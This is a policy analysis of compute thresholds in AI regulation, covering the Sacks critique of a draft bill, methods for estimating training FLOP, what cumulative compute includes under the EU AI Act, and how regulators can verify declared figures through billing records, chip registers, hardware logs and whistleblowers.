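David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, also criticized the draft, but from the opposite side. In a post on 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He argued that smaller firms would have to pay for safeguards designed for far more advanced systems, an expense that rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

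This is a sound objection to the compute figure alone. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, which many startups can raise. The EU already applies its presumption to such companies without a revenue test.

Anthropic's definition combines a compute threshold with a revenue or spending test. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the rules should apply only to companies that meet both. They would not cover a startup with $20 million in revenue and a $30 million research budget, even if it trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also noted that the combined threshold captures only a small number of developers.

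Whether this answers Sacks depends on whether the October draft kept the company test. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Both remarks suggest the test is still there, but neither mentions it. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate "thresholds", meaning the amount of harm that would justify blocking a model, not the amount of compute.

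If a law includes the test, the compute figure excludes hardly any companies. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can pay for a 10^25 FLOP run with less than 1 percent of its budget. For companies of that size, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 mainly determines how many of their smaller models the rules cover.

Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer, because the framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation, but AI companies' revenues and research budgets are growing much faster than prices. More companies will therefore pass the test each year. The annual review in the June framework could correct for this. Hashim describes the October draft as "remarkably rigid" and says it gives the Department of Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

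## How is training compute counted?

Developers have to estimate how many operations went into training a model, because data centres have no meter that records the total. They can calculate it either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both calculations are short, and they give similar answers for a conventional training run. Deciding which computation counts as part of a model's training is harder, and that decision can move the model across a legal threshold.

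### From the model and its data

The architecture-based estimate starts from the arithmetic done for each parameter. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model first uses each token to make a prediction (the forward pass). The training algorithm then works backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass).

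In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward pass takes four. One multiplication and one addition go into working out how the parameter itself affected the error. Another of each passes the error back to the previous layer of the model, whose parameters need adjusting too. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

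training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer freezes a parameter, keeping it fixed while training others, the computer can skip the first of the two backward calculations, and the count for that parameter drops to four operations per token. Updating the parameters adds almost no compute because it happens only once per large batch of tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because the company published nearly all the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, the model has 405 billion parameters and its pre-training took 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

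6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches Meta's own figure and is almost four times the EU threshold.

The formula leaves out part of a step called attention, in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. These comparisons take more computation as the text gets longer. In a 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues estimated the extra computation, as a share of the formula's total, at roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Llama's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4 percent for texts of 8,192 tokens but about 67 percent for texts of 131,072. Only about 5 percent of the training used such long texts, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues, whose more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula would undercount by much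 more for a model trained mainly on long documents.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cites Kaplan's paper for the same formula but seems to misstate when it applies. A footnote compares a twelfth of the text length with the model's number of parameters, where Kaplan's paper uses the model's width. Any modern language model meets the footnote's condition, however long its training texts are.

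The formula also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of smaller networks called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them, so the formula should count only the parameters active for a given token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for any one token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Entering all 600 billion parameters by mistake would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model well over the threshold.

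### From the chips and their running time

The hardware-based estimate needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved

The last factor is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent of peak as the usual range for language models. The Llama team achieved 38 to 43 percent.

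Meta's model card, reproduced on Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* page, gives the training time as 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, the generation after the A100. That is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Spread over 16,384 chips, the most that Meta used at once, it comes to about 78 days. Nvidia lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At 40 percent of peak, the result is

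30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This estimate is about 16 percent higher than the architecture-based figure. Lost time probably explains part of the gap. The Llama team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reported that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went into useful training. If the 30.84 million hours include the lost time, and it was close to 10 percent of the total, the estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10^25. The hours may also include some post-training, which the architecture-based figure leaves out.

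The share of peak performance achieved is the least certain input. With the same chip-hours, 20 percent would give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 60 percent would give 6.6 × 10^25. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, training an image model used 200,000 A100 chip-hours. The Commission assumes 50 percent of peak and gets about 10^23 FLOP, the figure it uses to indicate that a model is general-purpose. At 40 percent, roughly what Meta achieved, the same model would come to 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP and miss the criterion.

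The two methods are also not fully independent. To find the share of peak speed that the chips reach, Nvidia uses the model's architecture to calculate how many operations a batch of data requires, then divides by the time taken, the number of chips and their peak speed. An estimate that uses this share therefore partly repeats the architecture-based estimate.

A developer could instead measure the chips' activity directly, but that would include repeated calculations that the European Commission lets providers exclude. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, although the model learns nothing extra. The Llama team avoided doing this for texts of 8,192 tokens, so recalculation can explain little of the gap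 between Llama's two figures.

### How close is close enough?

Erben, Negele and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one from each method, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that a company report both and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. This average treats ratios evenly. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 1.18 times the lower one, and the higher one is about 1.18 times the mean. For Llama, it gives 4.1 × 10^25. (An annex to their study says "harmonic mean" instead, presumably by mistake. The two averages are nearly equal when the estimates are close.)

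Averaging two estimates gives a single number to use, but that number may still be wrong. If the estimates are 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25, their geometric mean is about 1.07 × 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. If the lower estimate was more accurate, though, the model might have been below the threshold.

Instead of adopting this remedy, the European Commission lets a provider choose any method, provided that in the provider's best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The annex has no rule for a model whose margin of error includes the threshold, though a cautious company would notify the Commission.

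The margin is also stricter on low reports than on high ones. In a typical pair of estimates, one is 1.4 times the other. If a company reports the lower one and the higher is correct, the error is 40 percent, which exceeds the margin. If it reports the higher one and the lower is correct, the error is 29 percent, which is within the margin.

In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, calls the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable, but accepts chip-time for a first assessment. It would also let developers ignore minor operations if they change the total by less than 5 percent. Erben, Negele and colleagues would use both methods but favour the hardware-based one overall, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. The Forum's preference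 makes sense for a developer's own calculation, since the developer already knows the design. An outside body has other needs, such as detecting false reports by comparing the figures from the two methods.

### What "cumulative" covers

Omissions from a company's compute count mattered much less when legislators drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on data generated by other models and on long periods of reinforcement learning. Both can take a lot of compute and often go uncounted.

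In *The Limits of Thresholds* (July 2024), written before the study or the guidelines existed, Cohere said it was technically uncertain how to calculate FLOP and asked policymakers for clearer definitions. Cohere develops language models and opposed heavy reliance on compute thresholds, but it was right on this point. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation and leaves the details to Recital 111, which counts all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

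The European Commission turned this into a general rule for assessing systemic risk, under which providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. One model can therefore have two correct totals. If its developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 for generating private training data, the narrower count is 9 × 10^24 and the cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25, which triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

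Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed a somewhat narrower definition, with three rules:

1. Count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, ask whether the computation changes those parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. It counts if the answer to either question is yes.
2. Estimate the total by both methods and take the geometric mean.
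3. Do not require detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

The third rule saves companies a lot of bookkeeping, but it is risky near the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and leaves 19 percent of it out of the architecture-based estimate, which is then 8.9 × 10^24. Even if the hardware-based estimate includes everything, the geometric mean of the two is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The study argues that thresholds are meant to separate models by factors of ten, so errors of this size hardly matter. That is reasonable when choosing where to put a threshold, but less so for a law that attaches duties to one exact number.

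### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, then learns from the scores. The six-operation formula covers only the learning. Each token the model writes in an attempt also needs a forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter, and a hard problem may take many long attempts.

Erben, Negele and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. They include the search because the resulting positions suited the system's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another system.

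The European Commission's annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its general rule covers attempts that help train the model. The annex's treatment of synthetic data (training material generated by a model) suggests that failed attempts count too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ten.

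The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that often score the attempts. It does not mention the compute used to run reward models, which probably counts under the general rule because the scores shape what the main model learns.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible. Erben, Negele and colleagues would instead exclude it if another developer could reuse the data, just as nobody counts the effort that went into writing a library of books. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which texts in a large data set came from a model, or from which one. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data generation, which makes their exclusion hard to reconcile with the Act.

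The difference can be large. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and its developer trains a new model of the same size on only the best trillion. Generating the data takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the training takes 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 by the Commission's count, so the presumption applies, but 2.4 × 10^24 by the study's count, which is less than a quarter of the threshold.

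Read literally, the exception for public data would also let the developer subtract the 8 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its trillion tokens. This is probably a minor problem, because few companies would want to give such expensive data to their competitors. A more ordinary problem is that when a company buys private synthetic data, the Commission's rule still applies, but the seller may not disclose how much compute it used.

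Distillation raises a similar question about the teacher, the stronger model whose outputs the new model learns from. Neither the Commission nor the study counts the compute used to train the teacher. Erben, Negele and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of that training benefited each student, because one teacher can help train any number of them. They do count the compute used to run the teacher when it takes part in the student's training, for example by supplying its estimated probability for each possible next token. The Commission's rules count this compute at least when the teacher's outputs are private training data.

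Running the teacher can account for most of the total compute, even when the teacher's own training is left out. If a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, its own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with 400 billion parameters that processes the same tokens once adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times as much. These figures don't measure how much capability the student gains from the teacher.

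Other uses of a second model add too little compute to matter. In one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers while comparing it with an earlier version of itself. Training took six operations per parameter per token, and running the earlier version took two. Over 150 million tokens, the two together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute.

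### Merged models and discarded runs

Developers sometimes train several models and combine their parameters into one. The European Commission says that the cumulative total should include the compute used to train the combined parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues sensibly add that shared training should be counted only once. If two models start from the same base, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each receives another 1.5 × 10^24 of training before they are merged, the merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. Adding the two models' totals would give 1.9 × 10^25, because that counts the base twice. Averaging several saved versions from a single training run adds almost nothing to the total, since each version already includes the training of the one before.

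They make an exception when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, and would count only the compute used to train the largest of these. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26, because they argue that combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They admit that a company could hide compute this way, although they know of no evidence that this is common. The exception seems inconsistent with their own rule for merged models. It also conflicts with the Commission's guidelines, which explicitly include the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

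The Frontier Model Forum looks instead at whether the parts were trained together. If a developer joins several models and then trains the combination, the result counts as one model, and its total includes the compute used to train each of them. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two models, even if customers only use them together.

The Forum, the Commission and the study agree more on discarded runs, and all three leave out experimental versions that do not become part of the final model. Researchers may learn a great deal from these experiments, but the Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. Otherwise, a company might have to count years of research towards its latest model, and nobody could determine how much of it to include.

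Whether the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data counts depends on why the data was discarded. If a company generates a million samples and keeps the best 100,000, it counts the compute for all million, but if the experiment fails and it discards every sample, it counts none. A company that runs ten small batches and keeps one might describe the other nine as either rejected samples or failed experiments.

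### Low-precision arithmetic

Storing numbers with fewer digits takes less memory and lets a chip work faster. According to Nvidia, the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its peak with 16-bit ones. The Commission, the study and the Frontier Model Forum all count each operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben, Negele and colleagues explain that, for the same number of operations, training with more precise numbers makes a model only marginally better.

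The number format doesn't affect the architecture-based estimate, but the hardware-based estimate has to use the peak speed for the format used in training. Applying the 8-bit peak to Llama's chip-hours would double the result to 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many training runs mix formats. When a company cannot separate them, the study recommends using the peak for the least precise one, which may overstate the total.

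Because operations count equally at any precision, developers can also reach a threshold faster by moving to less precise number formats. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and achieves the same share of peak speed can reach 10^25 FLOP in half the time on the same chips.

Erben, Negele and colleagues make an exception to equal counting for models whose parameters take up only about one bit each. Such models replace most multiplications with simple additions, and they suggest that the multiplier in the formula could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. A model with Llama's size and data would then count as about 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. But they derive the 0.16 from how much less energy the simpler operations use, not from how many operations the chip performs. If energy were the measure, 8-bit training should also have a lower multiplier, but they don't give it one.

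The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, whereas Executive Order 14110 also included integer operations. The Commission says that all operations count equally regardless of "floating-point precision", which does not clearly settle whether integer operations count. On a literal reading of the Act, a company could train a model largely with integer operations, perform far more than 10^25 of them, and stay below the threshold.

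## Can an outside body check the figure, and at what cost?

An outside body can probably check within days whether a declared compute figure fits the rest of what a developer reports. It cannot yet confirm the figure independently, because nearly all the information it would use comes from the developer. Finding a large undeclared training run is harder, because officials have no figure to start from and must first work out who had enough chips.

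### Checking a declared figure

The AI Act gives officials two ways to see a company's figure. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold must include supporting information. As Erben, Negele and colleagues point out, Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models to document the operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumption, and to hand this over on request. The second route is more useful for catching under-reporting because it also covers models that developers place below 10^25 FLOP. But developers do not have to keep this documentation for open-source models they place below the threshold. The Commission could still ask for the information, though the company might have to reconstruct it.

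Erben, Negele and colleagues propose that a notification include the number and type of chips, the share of peak speed the company expects to reach, and the shortest and longest planned duration of the run. It would also include the assumptions behind the estimate, such as the model's design, the size of the data set and the expected rate of hardware failures. A company will have most of this ready before the run begins. The information is commercially sensitive, and the European Commission requires providers to submit notifications through EU SEND, a platform meant to keep them confidential.

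With these inputs, an official can repeat the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates and compare them. Suppose a company declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model, and its records show that it had 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could supply

16,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about six times the declared figure and well above the EU threshold.

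The gap does not prove that the company filed a false report. At 40 percent of peak, the declared training would have occupied the whole cluster for about 15 days. The company may have used the cluster for the other 75 days to run experiments, train other models or serve finished models to customers. Such a split would be normal. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. The chips' running time therefore sets only an upper limit on the size of a run. For a closer estimate, the official would have to ask for the cluster's job records, which show what ran on which chips and when.

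Erben, Negele and colleagues consider the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of a training run implausibly far apart only if they differ by more than a factor of ten. By that lenient standard, a company could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP based on its model's design and 8 × 10^25 based on its chips without raising suspicion, even though the first figure is below the EU threshold and the second is eight times the threshold. The study notes that the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is not grounds for an accusation. But a threefold or fourfold gap would justify a letter asking for an explanation.

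### Electricity and cloud records

Electricity records can narrow down the possible explanations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, calculates a cluster's power needs by multiplying each chip's power rating by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 16,000 of them need about 22 megawatts. Over 90 days at full load, that comes to 48 gigawatt-hours, of which the declared run would account for just under 8. Idle chips draw much less power, so a bill close to 48 gigawatt-hours would show that the company kept the cluster busy throughout, but not what the chips were doing.

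This check also needs meter readings. Annex XI of the AI Act allows a provider that does not know its energy consumption to base the figure on the computing resources it used. If a provider does this, its energy figure is calculated from its compute figure, so the two will agree even if both are wrong.

Cloud companies can supply evidence that does not come from the developer. For billing, they already record the number and type of chips each customer rents, how long the customer rents them and how they are networked. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips, and lists billing data among the methods that regulators could use now.

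Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. According to Ansari, it was right 95 percent of the time across ten model designs. But if 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs are AI training, and the software errs equally often on every kind of job, it will raise about 50 false alarms and catch 9 or 10 real cases. A job's size is a more helpful clue, because few customers other than AI developers rent tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks.

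How much the cloud records add depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, so the records would come from the developer's parent company.

The usefulness of billing data also depends on the size of the customer. At 40 percent of peak performance, about 800 H100s would need to run for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so billing data could show that a startup that has rented far fewer has not reached that figure. For the largest developers, total compute use is almost no help in working out how much went into a particular model. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about four hours.

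Legal reach is another obstacle, because around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues. The EU can impose duties on a developer that sells in its market, but getting records from a data centre in Texas would require US cooperation or enforcement of EU law abroad. The researchers suggest a voluntary arrangement in which the developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This would be cheap and quick for a developer with nothing to hide, and officials could concentrate on the companies that declined.

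Without outside records of this kind, the official depends on the company's honesty. If a company makes up a model size, a data set and a number of chip-hours that agree with one another, comparing them will not expose the fraud. Erben, Negele and colleagues say that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware. The law does provide a deterrent, because a provider that supplies misleading information can be fined for that alone, as explained in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

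### Finding runs that nobody declared

To find an undeclared run, officials can start with the companies that rent out chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues describe a rule under which cloud companies would have to identify every customer that gets more than a set amount of compute, along with the customer's owners and intended use. Banks already do this to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, but not American ones.

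In one proposal that Ansari describes, the cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours, so the first warning might come at 3.5 million. The cloud company would not need to look at the customer's data or code. Ansari expects the method to be ready in the near term, without fundamental research. A single cloud company can easily check its customers' identities, but someone would also have to combine the totals of customers that use several cloud companies.

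Developers can also buy chips instead of renting them, so regulators could keep a register of large clusters and their owners. Some owners announce their purchases; Meta, for instance, said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. A law could require the rest to report, as Executive Order 14110 did for clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second. That reporting level would be much too high for enforcing the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 16,000-chip cluster above has a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second, less than a sixth of the reporting level, yet it could pass the EU threshold in under three weeks.

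Governments could fill gaps in the register by requiring chip makers to report large sales. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari, so tracking chips from the start is more practical than tracking most goods. Owners may later move or resell the chips, but a server at a known place can check where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, one of the few published prices for any of these methods.

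Officials can also look for unreported data centres using satellite images, infrared sensors or electricity data. A large AI cluster is hard to hide, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such a search would raise a false alarm. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend unilateral monitoring only as a last resort, against high-risk companies that officials suspect of persistent false reporting.

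A register shows who could have trained a large model, but not who did. It also works only while developers train large models in a few big clusters. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters by linking chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, so this is a concern for later years.

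### Working backwards from test scores

Once a model is on the market, officials can test it and estimate its training compute from its scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. They need no documents from the developer and only the access a customer has. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest using such tests to spot-check models that developers have declared well below the threshold.

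The method should be limited to spot checks because its estimates can be far off. When Epoch AI checked it on models with known compute, the 90 percent interval for the error ran from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 5. Five of the models were below 10^25 FLOP, and the method wrongly put two of them above. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 to train, and about three times the true figure for Llama 3 70B.

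Overestimates are likely to become more common because the method compares a new model with older ones, so gains from better techniques look like extra compute. Epoch AI also avoids using it for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on computation at the time of use. Most leading models now reason in this way, so the method no longer works for many of the models regulators care about most. At best, a surprisingly high score gives officials a reason to ask the developer for documents.

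### Reports from inside

An engineer who worked on a training run knows roughly how many chips it used and for how long. The engineer can therefore expose a false declaration that a comparison of documents would miss because the figures agree with one another. Relying on such reports costs the regulator little and requires no new technology, but someone must be willing to risk their career.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law from retaliation, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report violations of the Act. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office launched a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A separate channel takes reports from companies that build products on general-purpose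 models, but those companies are less likely to know anything about training compute.

A company that set out to conceal its training could weaken most of these checks. They are more reliable at catching mistakes and careless reporting.

### Logs kept by the chips

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for checking training runs without relying on the developer's word. During training, software built into the chips would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and record its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot changes. Inspectors would read the logs from a sample of chips, and the developer would give them a record of the training run. They would then check whether the training described in that record could have produced the logged snapshots, for example by repeating short stretches of it.

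Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, because a large run uses so many. If a run occupied a tenth of all the AI chips in a country and inspectors picked 50 chips at random, the chance that they would miss it would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Governments would have to track chips from the factory so that inspectors knew which ones existed. The developer would also have to trust the inspectors with its secrets. Shavit suggested that both sides agree on a neutral cluster for the checks, because the cryptographic methods that could keep the training record hidden would take too much computation.

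Three years later, some of the parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system. Ansari reports that the H100 already counts the floating-point operations it performs. Nvidia designed these counters to help programmers find faults, so they are not secure against tampering. Ansari still thinks regulators could adapt them for use within one country where companies cooperate. The H100 also has a protected area that can prove which software is running, but this does not yet work across the thousands of chips in a large training run.

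Engineers have also sketched chips with built-in meters. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would track how much computation the owner may still perform. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be larger to include protection against physical attacks. A meter that counts every operation would also count experiments and inference, so officials would still need to know which operations belonged to which model.

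Ansari classes both metering and Shavit-style logging as needing research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies began at the end of 2026, regulators could first rely on the hardware between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by which time the EU threshold may have changed several times.

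The readiness ratings in the table are Ansari's, except those for comparing estimates, test scores and whistleblowers, which regulators can use today.

| Method | Ready? | Cost | What the outside body learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparing estimates** | Now | Probably a few days of an engineer's time | Model size, amount of data, chip-hours |
| **Electricity records** | Now for rough detection; near term for recognising AI training | Low, since data centres already meter their power | Electricity use of a site |
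| **Cloud billing data** | Now | Low, since cloud companies already collect it | Chips rented and hours used, but no code or data |
| **Identifying cloud customers** | Near term | Paperwork for every large customer | Owners and stated purpose |
| **Register of chips** | Near term | Reporting by makers and owners; under $1 million for location checks | Who owns chips and where they are |
| **On-site inspection** | Now | High, because inspectors have to travel and cannot watch continuously | Hardware and layout of the site |
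| **Test scores** | Now, but not for reasoning models | Low | Nothing that a customer could not learn |
| **Whistleblowers** | Now | Low for the regulator, possibly high for the person | Whatever the person knows |
| **On-chip meters and logs** | Needs research and development | Years of chip design and replacement | Operations performed, possibly the training record |

### Estimating without the developer's help

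Epoch AI cannot require developers to answer its questions, so its work shows how much outsiders can learn from whatever information is public. For Mistral Large, a French model, it divided the reported cost of training by the rental price of chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from Anthropic's remark that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

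Outside estimates can depend on judgement as much as on arithmetic. Inflection AI, an American startup, said that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. But the company had reported 10^25 FLOP for the previous version, and the new one did better on tests. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the new model had used at least as much compute and recorded it at 10^25. This is a sensible guess, but the company could equally have found a more efficient way to train.

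Epoch AI grades its estimates by how uncertain they are. It gives 90 percent odds that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The 90 percent range for that estimate runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A speculative estimate would have to exceed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP before its whole range was above the EU threshold of 10^25.

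Epoch AI's estimates also differ slightly from the AI Act in which compute they include. For each model, Epoch AI's main figure includes the compute used for pre-training and for training any existing models built into it, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately. The figure can therefore be too low for legal purposes even if it is accurate by Epoch AI's definition.

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but had high-precision estimates for only nine of them. It named another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. Public information is therefore enough to identify most of the obvious cases, but it leaves many doubtful ones. The European Commission is in a much better position because it can ask the developers of those 22 models for their figures.

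### What the AI Office asked for in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

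Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

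Virkkunen did not mention training compute, and there is no public sign that the requests covered evidence for companies' figures. The requests seem to concern what companies do after classification rather than whether the classification is right. This is a reasonable priority for the leading developers, because a more exact figure would change nothing for a company whose model is far above the threshold, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice. Checking compute would matter more for companies that declare a figure just below 10^25 FLOP, or none at all.

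The AI Office may already have some compute figures from elsewhere. Providers have had to notify it of models above the threshold since August 2025, and it has held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request in August because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. But in March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an AI Office official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can now send a second one and then fine the company for failing to answer.

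### Staff time and access compared with a capability evaluation

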